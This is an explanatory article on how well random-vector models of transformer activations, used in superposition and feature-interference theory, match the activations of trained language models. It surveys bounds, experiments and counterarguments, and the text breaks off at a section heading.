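# Random-vector models of transformer internals and whether they hold for real activations

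## What it means to model a transformer's internals with random vectors

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training determines these numbers, and no simple formula describes the result. Researchers who want to prove a theorem about a transformer, or simulate one with less computation, therefore often replace some of the real vectors with random ones. An analysis or simulation that does this is a random-vector model. Random vectors are easier to analyze because almost any two of them in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, and a few lines of algebra give the size of the remaining overlap. But text is not random and training arranges the vectors, so a result that holds for random vectors may fail in a real model.

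### The vectors in question

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a learned vector called an embedding. A stack of layers updates the vector at each position in the text, and another set of vectors, the unembeddings, turns the final state into scores for the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the standard design, activations have the same number of entries, d, at every layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists d = 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and d = 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B, both older open models.

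Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query vector and a key vector from each activation, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information moves from the second token to the first.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a model could hold at most d features, where d is its width, the number of dimensions in its activation space. Real models appear to hold many more. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet,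 far more than that model's width. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Overlap between feature directions causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first feature's direction gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1.

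### Why random vectors are nearly orthogonal

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposites. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (Demski, Ustun and colleagues, 2014) gives a short derivation of how this cosine behaves when the vectors are random.

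Take two independent random vectors v and w, scaled to length 1. Their cosine is the sum v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum has mean 0. To get the variance, square the sum and average. The cross terms, such as v₁w₁v₂w₂, average to zero, again because the signs are symmetric. That leaves d terms of the form v_i²w_i². The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Each of the d remaining terms therefore averages 1/d², and together they make 1/d:

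mean of the cosine = 0, standard deviation of the cosine = 1/√d.

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.016 at d = 4,096. (Luisto mistakenly calls this the "expected value" of the cosine.) At these widths the distribution is very close to a bell curve, so a cosine beyond ±0.1 occurs in roughly one pair in 180 at d = 768 and in fewer than one pair in a billion at d = 4,096. The exact distribution of the coordinates matters little, because the argument needs only that they be independent and symmetric about zero. Demski and colleagues, for example, drew each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1.

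A d-dimensional space holds at most d exactly orthogonal directions. If cosines up to some tolerance ε are acceptable, the number grows at least as fast as e^(cε²d) for some constant c, which is exponential in d at a fixed ε. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering these large, nearly orthogonal sets in 1993, and adds that independent random draws produce them with high probability. Random draws work because the chance that a given pair exceeds the tolerance falls roughly as e^(−ε²d/2), while N vectors form only about N²/2 pairs. N can therefore reach the order of e^(ε²d/4) before a pair that exceeds the tolerance becomes likely.

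The exponential growth in the number of nearly orthogonal directions is less impressive at the widths of real models. Luisto worked through the usual proof, which relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions while roughly keeping their distances. For 768 dimensions and a generous tolerance of one third, the proof guarantees only 13 directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. With a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees more than d directions only when d is close to 30,000. Luisto did far better by constructing the directions through sampling, pruning and numerical optimisation, obtaining 8,000 in 768 dimensions with all cosines within ±0.082. If 8,000 directions were simply drawn at random, they would form about 32 million pairs, and the worst pair would have a cosine near 0.2. The figure 1/√d describes the cosine of a typical pair,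 but the worst in a large set can be five times as large.

### Interference from many features at once

An activation usually contains many features, so the quantity of interest is the combined error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, split the reading of a feature into its parts. Suppose the activation is the sum of f_j w_j over all features j, where w_j is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and f_j its strength. Projecting onto the direction of feature i gives

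w_i · h = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j, with the sum over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference. Now let k other features be active, each at strength 1, so that the sum contains k overlaps. If the overlaps are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d, their variances add up to k/d, and

standard deviation of the interference = √(k/d).

With 100 other active features and d = 4,096, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. At d = 768, the standard deviation is 0.36. A cut-off of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, is 3.2 standard deviations above zero in the wider model, so about one inactive feature in 1,500 would be misread as active. That error rate is tolerable for many purposes, but in a model with a million features it means several hundred false readings on every token, unless a further step filters them out.

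The interference grows with the square root of k because positive and negative overlaps largely offset each other. If 100 overlaps of the typical size 1/64 all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.56, which is larger than the signal. Shi and colleagues bound the interference without assuming any cancellation. It is at most kμ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. They combine this with the Welch bound, a minimum for μ that applies to every set with more vectors than dimensions. With at least twice as many features as dimensions and k = 100, keeping kμ below 0.5 takes a width of about 20,000 or more. In the random calculation, errors mostly stay below 0.5 at a width of 4,096. Whether that smaller width is enough for a real model depends largely on whether its overlaps cancel as random ones do.

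### What an analysis can randomise

The phrase "random-vector model" covers analyses that randomise quite different things.

Some models randomise the directions of features or the embeddings of tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations for testing sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It gives every artificial feature a random unit vector, with an optional step that pushes the vectors further apart. Many theorems about associative memory, in which a weight matrix stores facts as pairs of vectors, also treat token embeddings as random vectors.

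Others randomise the activations or the inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The networks learned feature directions that formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular figures, even though the inputs were random.

Finally, the randomness can be in the network's initial weights. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Even in these networks, random initial weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and training with certain penalties or noise then keeps them together.

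These categories overlap a little, because an embedding matrix consists of weights and its rows are directions. But a result about one kind of randomness may not apply to another. For example, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones destroys what the network learned, but giving it random inputs does not.

### How much the analysis assumes

Two analyses can both mention near-orthogonal vectors and lean on premises of very different strength.

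The weakest premise is incoherence, which bounds the largest overlap between any two vectors in a set and doesn't require them to be random. For example, Luisto starts with the 768 coordinate axes in 768 dimensions and adds two directions, one with all coordinates equal and one with coordinates of equal size and alternating sign. No two of these 770 directions have a cosine above 0.037. Anyone who can measure the vectors can check incoherence directly, but it supports only the pessimistic bound kμ.

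Assuming that the directions were drawn at random is a stronger premise. Random directions have small pairwise overlaps, and their sums are also well behaved. Shi and colleagues cite a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With suitable random directions, an optimisation procedure can recover any k active features out of N exactly from a width proportional to k log(N/k). Some systems are built with random directions. Demski and colleagues gave every word a fixed random vector and represented a word mainly by the sum of the random vectors of the words around it. They trained on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia, with 512 dimensions, and compared the result with word2vec, a then-recent method that learns its vectors. On a standard set of analogy questions ("small is to smallest as big is to what?"), the random sums scored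 46.5% and word2vec 41.7%. With the whole of Wikipedia, the random system stayed at about 47%, while word2vec reached 62.7%.

The remaining premise is independence, meaning that which features or tokens occur together is unrelated to how their vectors overlap. Drawing directions without looking at the data guarantees this, which is probably why so many derivations never mention it. In a trained model it is a separate claim, and it can fail even when a histogram of all the cosines looks exactly like the random one. Suppose that the 100 features active alongside feature i each have a cosine of +0.01 with it. At d = 4,096, each of these overlaps is smaller than one standard deviation, so no single pair would look unusual. Together they add 1 to the reading, as much as feature i itself does.

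The failure can also help the model. Shi and colleagues point out that features which rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with almost no harm, while features which often occur together may reinforce each other if their directions align. The formula √(k/d) can therefore be too high or too low, and incoherence alone isn't enough to tell which.

### An early case: word vectors

Before the transformer existed, researchers were already asking whether learned vectors behave like random ones. For decades, they had built word vectors, one fixed vector per word, based on which words appear together in a large body of text. In 2013, word2vec popularized versions learned by a neural network. It was unclear why simple arithmetic on word vectors solved analogies, or why the dot product of two vectors roughly matched the words' pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how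 much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, proposed an explanation based on isotropy, meaning that vectors spread evenly over all directions. In their model, a "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly over the unit sphere. At each step, word w appears with probability proportional to e^(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Converting these quantities into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function Z_c. This sum depends on c, which ordinarily makes the algebra intractable.

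Isotropy removes the obstacle. Arora and colleagues assumed that each word vector is a random Gaussian vector times a bounded random factor for its length. Z_c is then a sum of many independent terms, and its expected value depends only on the length of c, because no direction is special. It therefore stays close to one constant, Z, for nearly every topic. Averaging over topics becomes a standard Gaussian integral and gives

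log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z and log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z.

Subtracting the log probabilities of the two individual words from the log probability of the pair gives PMI ≈ v_w · v_w′/d, the relation that needed explaining.

Word vectors are unlikely to be literally random draws, since words with related meanings cluster. Arora and colleagues showed that their argument requires only two weaker properties. Z_c must be nearly constant, and the singular values of the matrix of word vectors (its strengths along its principal axes) must be broadly similar in size, as they would be for a random matrix. Both properties are compatible with clusters, and both can be measured.

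Arora and colleagues measured the partition function and the singular values on word vectors trained on about 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 68,430 words. For 1,000 random directions c, the partition function mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The singular values had a quadratic mean of 34.3 and a minimum of 11, a ratio of about 3. The same ratio was 1.4 for GloVe, 3.1 for the skip-gram version of word2vec and 10.1 for the CBOW version. They considered all of these ratios small constants and therefore counted them as support for their model.

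That standard is lenient. A truly random matrix with that many rows and a few hundred columns would have a ratio of about 1.1, whereas a ratio of 3 means that the weakest axis carries only a tenth of the average variance. The two tests can also miss a case where all the vectors lean towards one common axis. A randomly chosen c has a cosine of only about 1/√d with that axis, so the lean barely affects Z_c. The smallest singular value reveals an axis with almost no variance, but is a poor way to detect one with too much.

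Two years later, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found such a crowded axis in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Training pulls a word's vector towards the context vectors of words that occur near it, and pushes it away from the context vectors of a few randomly chosen "negative" words. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text, sampled 400 words from four frequency bands, and took the dot product of each word's vector with the average vector. All the products were large and positive. The word vectors occupied a narrow cone, and the context vectors pointed the opposite way.

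Mimno and Thompson traced the cone to the negative samples. Early in training, all the dot products are near zero, so each negative sample pushes as hard as the one real neighbour pulls. With five negative samples, the total push is five times as strong as the pull, and the two sets of vectors quickly move apart. When they varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each setting, the vectors moved closer to their common direction as the number rose, and the random start made no visible difference. GloVe vectors, trained on word co-occurrences from the same text, did not form a cone, although their arrangement did depend on word frequency.

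So the lean came from the training objective, and isotropic vectors from one method are weak evidence that another method will produce them too. This applies to transformers, which have different training objectives again and whose activations also often lean towards common directions. The lean also affected task results surprisingly little. When Mimno and Thompson removed it by subtracting the average vector from every vector, the correlation with human similarity ratings moved from 0.283 to 0.271 on one benchmark and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. A set of vectors can therefore violate the random assumption badly in one respect, and correcting that may barely change the results on a particular task.

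Researchers have drawn three conclusions from these facts. Some think random vectors are accurate enough, because a model that reads many features by simple projection has to keep them close to orthogonal anyway. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves this for feature and readout vectors with lengths near 1. Others think learned structure changes the results, because related features overlap in meaningful ways. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence of this overlap. The most sceptical view is that random vectors are useful only as a baseline that shows what a measurement gives when the claimed structure is absent.

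## The case that random vectors are accurate enough

Defenders of random-vector models argue that the models' conclusions depend less on randomness than they appear to. Many of the theorems hold for any set of vectors with small overlaps, which a network that reads features by projection needs anyway. Random directions also come close to the smallest overlaps that geometry permits, so training can reduce the overlaps only slightly by spreading the vectors further apart. If this is right, replacing learned vectors with random ones may change some constants but not the conclusions.

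### Storing a feature and reading it back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, works out much of this argument as mathematics. Its subject is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models store features linearly, which Garg and colleagues split into two claims. Linear representation is the weighted sum of feature directions introduced above. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers the strength of each feature. In symbols, feature i has a representation vector a_i and a probe vector b_i. The activation is h = Σ z_j a_j, where z_j is the strength of feature j, and accessibility within a tolerance ε requires

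|b_i · h − z_i| < ε for every feature i and every allowed input.

The allowed inputs are all those with at most k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

Representation alone does not guarantee accessibility. With m features in total, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover the active ones by the compressed-sensing procedure mentioned earlier. But that procedure searches through all the combinations of strengths that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total size. A neuron in the next layer can't run such a search. It takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple nonlinear function, so it can use in one step only what a dot product can extract. Under this restriction, Garg and colleagues prove that the required width grows almost with the square of k. For a fixed ε,

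d = O(k² log m) is sufficient, and d = Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) is necessary,

where O means "at most a constant times" and Ω "at least a constant times". Both expressions grow only with the logarithm of m. The number of stored features can therefore still be exponential in the width, and the expensive quantity is the number active at once.

The proof that this width suffices starts with random vectors, whose coordinates are +1/√d or −1/√d, decided by coin flips. By the same pair-counting argument as before, the chance that any overlap among m such vectors exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). This falls to a chosen failure probability δ when

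d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Now use each feature's direction as its own probe. The error then stays below kμ, and setting μ = ε/k gives the stated bound.

This proof uses randomness only in its first half, to show that a set of directions with small overlaps exists. The second half is the pessimistic bound kμ, which holds for any incoherent set, so a trained model can satisfy the theorem without having random vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also avoids random directions. It assumes sparse features and a "well-behaved" matrix of directions, and compares the true dictionary of features with rivals that reproduce the same activations. An efficient rival either matches the true dictionary or needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. However, this result requires inputs that cover each combination of features, which is a strong assumption about text.

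The formula is loose because it relies on incoherence alone. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it covers only about four active features at d = 4,096. Covering 100 active features would require a width of 2.6 million, even though a million dimensions are enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

### A limit that applies to every arrangement

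The lower bound from Garg and colleagues shows that a learned arrangement cannot do much better than a random one in their version of the problem. The dot products of all probes with all representation vectors form an m × m matrix, with b_i · a_j in row i and column j. Accessibility requires the diagonal entries to be close to 1. Because the vectors have d coordinates, the matrix has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent.

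Noga Alon proved that if an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and every other entry is smaller than μ in absolute value, its rank must be at least a constant times log n/(μ² log(1/μ)). So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k in absolute value.

It takes about k such entries together to produce an error of ε, so one alone is harmless. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which shows that each group contains at least one interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then gives the minimum number of interfering pairs overall. That number is large enough that some probe must interfere with at least 2k features. At least k of these features push the reading in the same direction, and an input that activates exactly k of those produces an error greater than ε.

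The lower bound holds whether the vectors are random, learned or designed by hand, because the argument makes no assumption about where they came from. A version of it covers features that are either on or off, and adding a bias and a monotonic activation function to the probe does not avoid the bound. When m is much larger than k, no arrangement can beat the random construction by more than a factor of roughly log k. This is probably the best theoretical reason to use random directions as a model of learned ones.

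The result leaves its constants unspecified, so it describes how the width grows but gives no usable number for a particular model. It also requires the tolerance ε to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which allows at most 36 active features when there are a million features and ε is 0.5. More importantly, a model may not need every feature to be readable in every sparse combination, as the theorem requires. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ linear probes, far fewer than the number of features. A model that reads only some features, on the inputs that occur in practice, could do much better than the bound.

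Large cosines between feature directions do not by themselves prevent a model from reading the features accurately. A simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues shows why. It starts with a nearly orthogonal set of directions and adds two spare dimensions. Every representation vector has the value 3 in one spare dimension, and every probe has the value 3 in the other. Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own representation vector. But the dot product of any probe with any representation vector is unchanged, so reading works exactly as before. Accuracy depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector.

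Keeping all the vectors close to length 1 excludes such cases, but the bound that Garg and colleagues derive is still loose. With lengths of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it allows cosines of up to 0.55 between representation vectors.

### What independence is worth

The gap between four active features and 100 comes from the bound kμ, which assumes that the overlaps between directions never cancel. In an example with a million random directions at d = 4,096 and 100 features active at strength 1, each active feature's overlap with an absent feature has a standard deviation of 1/64.

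If the active set is unrelated to the overlaps, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, as before. If the active features are instead the 100 with the largest positive overlaps with the one being read, those overlaps are the top 0.01% of a bell curve. They average 3.96 standard deviations, or 0.062, and add up to about 6.2. The directions and the number of active features are the same in both cases, but the error in the second is 40 times as large, and six times the size of a real signal.

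A random choice would never produce the second case, since there are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 features from a million. But a much less extreme case is enough to do damage, because 100 overlaps of +0.01, as in the earlier example, add up to a full signal.

The two kinds of theorem correspond to these two cases. For one typical active set, the largest error over all m features is about √(k/d) · √(2 ln m), so keeping it below ε requires a width d of about 2k ln m/ε². For the worst active set, the error is roughly k√(2 ln(m/k)/d), and the required width becomes 2k² ln(m/k)/ε². The extra factor of k comes from requiring the bound to hold for every sparse input.

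Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves the typical-input version with explicit constants. The theorem takes any fixed set of k active features, with strengths of at most 1, and draws the directions independently of that set and its strengths. Without other noise, and with a failure probability of δ, all the readings stay within ε if

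d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For the example above, with δ = 1%, this gives a width of about 15,300, compared with 2.6 million for the worst-case formula. At d = 4,096, it covers 26 active features instead of four. Even the favourable theorem falls short of 100 active features at that width, because it requires all million readings to be accurate at once, and a few hundred false readings count as failure.

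Vompa assumes that the directions were chosen independently of the text, but it allows features to be correlated with each other. If each fixed active set fails for at most 1% of the possible draws of directions, then, averaged over draws, at most 1% of the active sets that occur in text will fail, whatever the text is like. This holds even if "Christmas" and "December" appear together in every second document. Correlations in language therefore don't refute a random-vector model by themselves. A valid objection based on them would be that training matched the overlaps between directions to those correlations, for instance so that related features reinforce each other.

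Authors often make the independence assumption in passing. *Some costs of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, multiplies the noise from one active feature by the square root of the number of active features because the individual terms "add up like a random walk", which assumes that they are independent. The post also takes √(8 ln m/d) as the typical noise from a single feature, which is 0.16 for m = 1 million features in d = 4,096 dimensions. The typical overlap between two random vectors is actually 1/√d, or 0.016, so the post overestimates the size of each term by a factor of about ten, although its assumption about how the terms combine is optimistic.

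Vompa checked the typical-input theory in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and widths from 64 to 512, running 40,000 trials per combination of settings. The predicted failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rarer. The simulations used random directions and randomly chosen active sets, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that it applies to language models, a connection Vompa calls speculative.

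Vompa ran one experiment on real activations, and it exposed a different weakness. Sparse autoencoders usually estimate all the features in one step. Vompa compared this with two methods that correct for interference over several steps, using activations from Qwen3-4B, a language model, and CLIP, an image model. Both methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with one-step reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100. Removing the strongest feature before looking for the next reduced the increase to 0.041, but adjusting all the features together for 16 rounds raised it to 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference to the very unequal feature strengths in language models.

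Unequal feature strengths also affect the random calculation. The standard deviation of the interference is √(Σf_j²/d), where f_j is the strength of active feature j. This reduces to √(k/d) when all k active features have strength 1. At d = 4,096, a single feature of strength 30 produces a standard deviation of 0.47, three times that produced by 100 features of strength 1.

### How close random directions are to the best packing

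Even if training does arrange the vectors, it may not be able to improve much on a random arrangement. *How much superposition is there*, a 2026 LessWrong post that credits its mathematics to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, tries to estimate the possible improvement. For each vector in a set, it takes the largest absolute cosine with any other vector, then averages these values. The exact distribution of the cosine between two random vectors is known, so this average can be computed for random sets far too large to simulate.

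Features in a small benchmark can overlap more than the far more numerous features of a large model, because the large model is wider. SynthSAEBench places 16,000 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and each feature's largest cosine with another averages 0.14. For ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, roughly one for every token of a typical training run, the average would be about 0.08.

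The post then compares random placement with the best possible placement. It treats each vector as excluding a cap-shaped region of the sphere around itself and counts how many caps fit. This gives √(2 ln m/d), the same leading term as for random vectors, so the post concludes that clever placement gains essentially nothing.

The cap argument does not prove this, because caps of the size needed for that formula can overlap. Counting them gives only a minimum for how many vectors fit, and a better arrangement might fit more. Alon's theorem limits the possible improvement. For a largest overlap of μ, m random directions need a width of order ln m/μ², and the best arrangement can reduce this by at most a factor of order ln(1/μ). That factor is modest but not negligible at practical sizes. Luisto's 8,000 optimised directions in 768 dimensions all had pairwise cosines within ±0.082. The largest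 cosine among 8,000 random directions in the same space would average about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.082 would take about three times the width.

The post's conclusion holds up far better for the average squared overlap, which determines the interference on a typical input. Take the m × m matrix of dot products between m unit vectors. Its eigenvalues add up to m and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. This is also the sum of all the squared entries. Removing the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

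average squared overlap ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The squared overlap between random vectors averages 1/d, so the best arrangement could lower the average by about 10% for 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, but by only 0.4% for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. Training can remove the pairs that overlap most, but if which features are active is unrelated to how much they overlap, it cannot noticeably reduce ordinary interference below the random estimate. Training can easily increase interference, because the inequality sets a minimum and no maximum. Vectors that crowd into a cone, as the skip-gram vectors did, have a much larger average squared overlap.

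### What training does to the overlaps

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give a reason why training should push overlaps down towards that minimum. A language model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is known to fall in a regular way as models grow. They propose that part of this fall comes from shrinking overlaps.

Researchers trained small networks, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, to compress up to 10,240 artificial features into a narrower layer of width d and reconstruct them. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i receives an unwanted contribution proportional to w_i · w_j, where w_i is the direction of feature i. The loss counts squared errors, so it grows with the squared overlap between directions. That squared overlap is about 1/d when the directions are well spread, so the loss should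 also be proportional to 1/d.

Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the training rule to push all the feature vectors towards length 1, which made the network represent every feature. The loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three distributions of feature frequency. When they instead penalised long vectors, the network dropped the rarer features, and how the loss fell with width depended heavily on the feature frequencies.

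Training made the arrangement of vectors in these small networks considerably different from a random one, but the 1/d law still held over a wide range of frequency distributions. Among the more strongly represented features, which tended to be the frequent ones, the absolute overlaps were usually much more uniform than those of random vectors, and so closer to an equiangular arrangement, in which every pair has the same absolute cosine. When feature frequencies fell off steeply, the overlaps were less uniform than random ones. Weakly represented features had average squared overlaps above 1/d, in some cases close to 1.

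Liu and colleagues then tested real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, scaled its unembedding vector to length 1 and computed the cosine of every pair. The average squared cosine roughly followed 1/d, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They also fitted the models' losses on four text collections, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The part of the loss that depended on width fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

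This is evidence from real weights, but it supports a fairly weak claim. Random vectors, equiangular vectors and any other set that spreads over a fixed fraction of the available dimensions would all give 1/d up to a constant. The comparison with random vectors covers only the small networks, not the output heads. An average over all pairs of tokens also doesn't show whether the overlaps are mainly between related tokens. Liu and colleagues expect some of that, since "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like" and training should pull their vectors together. The exponent is also hard to attribute to overlaps alone, because the larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how much of the loss comes from depth.

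### Computing with overlapping features

A model must compute with its features as well as store them and read them back, and errors could grow at every step. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simple task. Given m features that are each on or off, with at most s on at once, a single layer must make available the logical AND of every pair.

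The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair. A neuron that adds the two features, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 1 only if both features are on. A million features would need 500 billion such neurons. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer by having each neuron serve many pairs:

1. Connect each feature to each neuron with probability p = log² m/√d, where d is now the number of neurons. Every connection has weight 1.
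2. Let each neuron add up its connected features, subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero. Its output is then positive only if at least two of its features are on.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. There are about p²d = log⁴ m of them.

If both features are on, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1, so their average is also at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the group gives a false output only when it is also connected to another active feature. The chance of that is at most about s·p, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. If neither is on, a false output requires two other active features to be connected to the same neuron, which is rarer still. The error is therefore of order s² log² m/√d, and the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

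In this construction, the network's weights are random. This randomness ensures that every pair of features shares enough neurons and that three or four features rarely share many. A further theorem uses the feature directions, because the inputs themselves are in superposition. The layer first reads each feature by projecting onto its direction, and the proof requires only that these directions be almost orthogonal. The required width rises to about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

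Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no training already contains all the pairwise ANDs in readable form. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. This works because two weights of the same sign add up to a larger total when both features are on. The theorem suggests that such computation is easy to start learning. It also means that a probe's ability to read a combination of features is not good evidence that the model uses it.

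Hänni and colleagues compute in many steps by alternating these layers with error-correcting layers that reduce the accumulated interference. A network of width about m^(2/3) can then imitate a many-layer logical circuit of width m, again with s fixed and logarithmic factors ignored. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* later showed that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. It also gives a construction for pairwise ANDs that comes close to this limit. The single-layer result above uses far fewer neurons, probably because it leaves the readout vectors, one for each pair, outside the network.

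The multi-layer theorem holds for all but a negligible fraction of the possible sparse combinations of features, regardless of how often each occurs. The exceptions could still make up a large share of real text if text keeps returning to the same combinations and the feature vectors in them overlap badly.

The theorems are also asymptotic, and their logarithmic factors are very large at realistic sizes. For the single-layer construction, the sketched proof uses a width proportional to log⁸ m, where m is the number of features, and log⁸ m is about 1.3 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse at all. For evidence from real activations, they cite Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that GPT-2 small's output barely changes when its activations move a small distance. Error correction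 would produce this effect, but Hänni and colleagues consider the finding only weak evidence for it.

### What each result assumes

The table lists the results roughly from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

| Result | Assumption about the vectors | Assumption about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every feature takes a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) (Garg and colleagues) | None | None beyond sparsity; every combination of k features must be readable |
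| The average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) | Length 1 | None |
| A width of order k² log m is enough to read every feature (Garg and colleagues) | Incoherence; random draws only show that such a set exists | At most k active features |
| One layer can compute all pairwise ANDs (Hänni and colleagues) | Almost orthogonal feature directions and random connections | At most s active features, each on or off |
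| Loss falls roughly as 1/d (Liu and colleagues) | Average squared overlap near 1/d | Feature frequencies that do not fall off too steeply |
| Many layers can imitate a wider logical circuit (Hänni and colleagues) | As for pairwise ANDs, plus error-correcting layers | Sparsity at every step; a negligible fraction of inputs may fail |
| A width of order k log m is enough for a typical input (Vompa) | Independent random directions | Active features and their strengths unrelated to the directions |

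## The case that learned structure changes the results

Some researchers argue that the position of a feature's direction relative to the others carries information that the transformer uses. If they are right, a random-vector model can predict the amount of interference correctly and still omit part of what it should explain.

### Position as information

In a thought experiment from 2024, a researcher has a perfect sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs every activation exactly and gives each feature one clear meaning. She tells a colleague what every feature means and when it is active, and he builds a copy of the activation space using any nearly orthogonal directions he chooses. If superposition explained everything important about the activation space, a model would work as well with the copy as with the original.

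The months of the year show how learned structure might change the results. If the twelve months lie in order on a circle, a rotation by 120° moves each one forward by four, so a later layer can use the same operation for "four months after November" and "four months after February". If the months were twelve unrelated random directions, the layer would have to store a separate answer for each. A researcher could send a colleague the autoencoder's table of directions, but neither of them would understand such a large set of numbers.

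A defender of superposition can make the weaker claim that feature directions are random apart from a specified matrix of correlations between features. For a million features, this matrix has about 500 billion distinct entries, and it is doubtful that anyone could understand it. The weaker claim also concedes most of the argument. If the entries are dot products between directions, they fix the whole arrangement except for a rotation of the entire space, which leaves almost nothing random. If they instead describe which features are active together, the defender needs a rule for turning this information into directions, and the superposition hypothesis doesn't include one.

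*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share them to save space, since the two topics rarely appear together. The paper calls this incidental interference. The days of the week may share dimensions because the model needs to represent their order, which the paper calls structural interference.

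Their illustration places five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The average squared overlap between the five vectors is 0.175, close to the minimum of 0.167 for any five vectors in three dimensions and well below the 0.333 expected for random vectors. Swapping "rock" and "heads" would leave this average unchanged, but the arrangement would no longer group related features together. Average overlap therefore can't show whether the positions carry information.

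### Circles and clusters in language models

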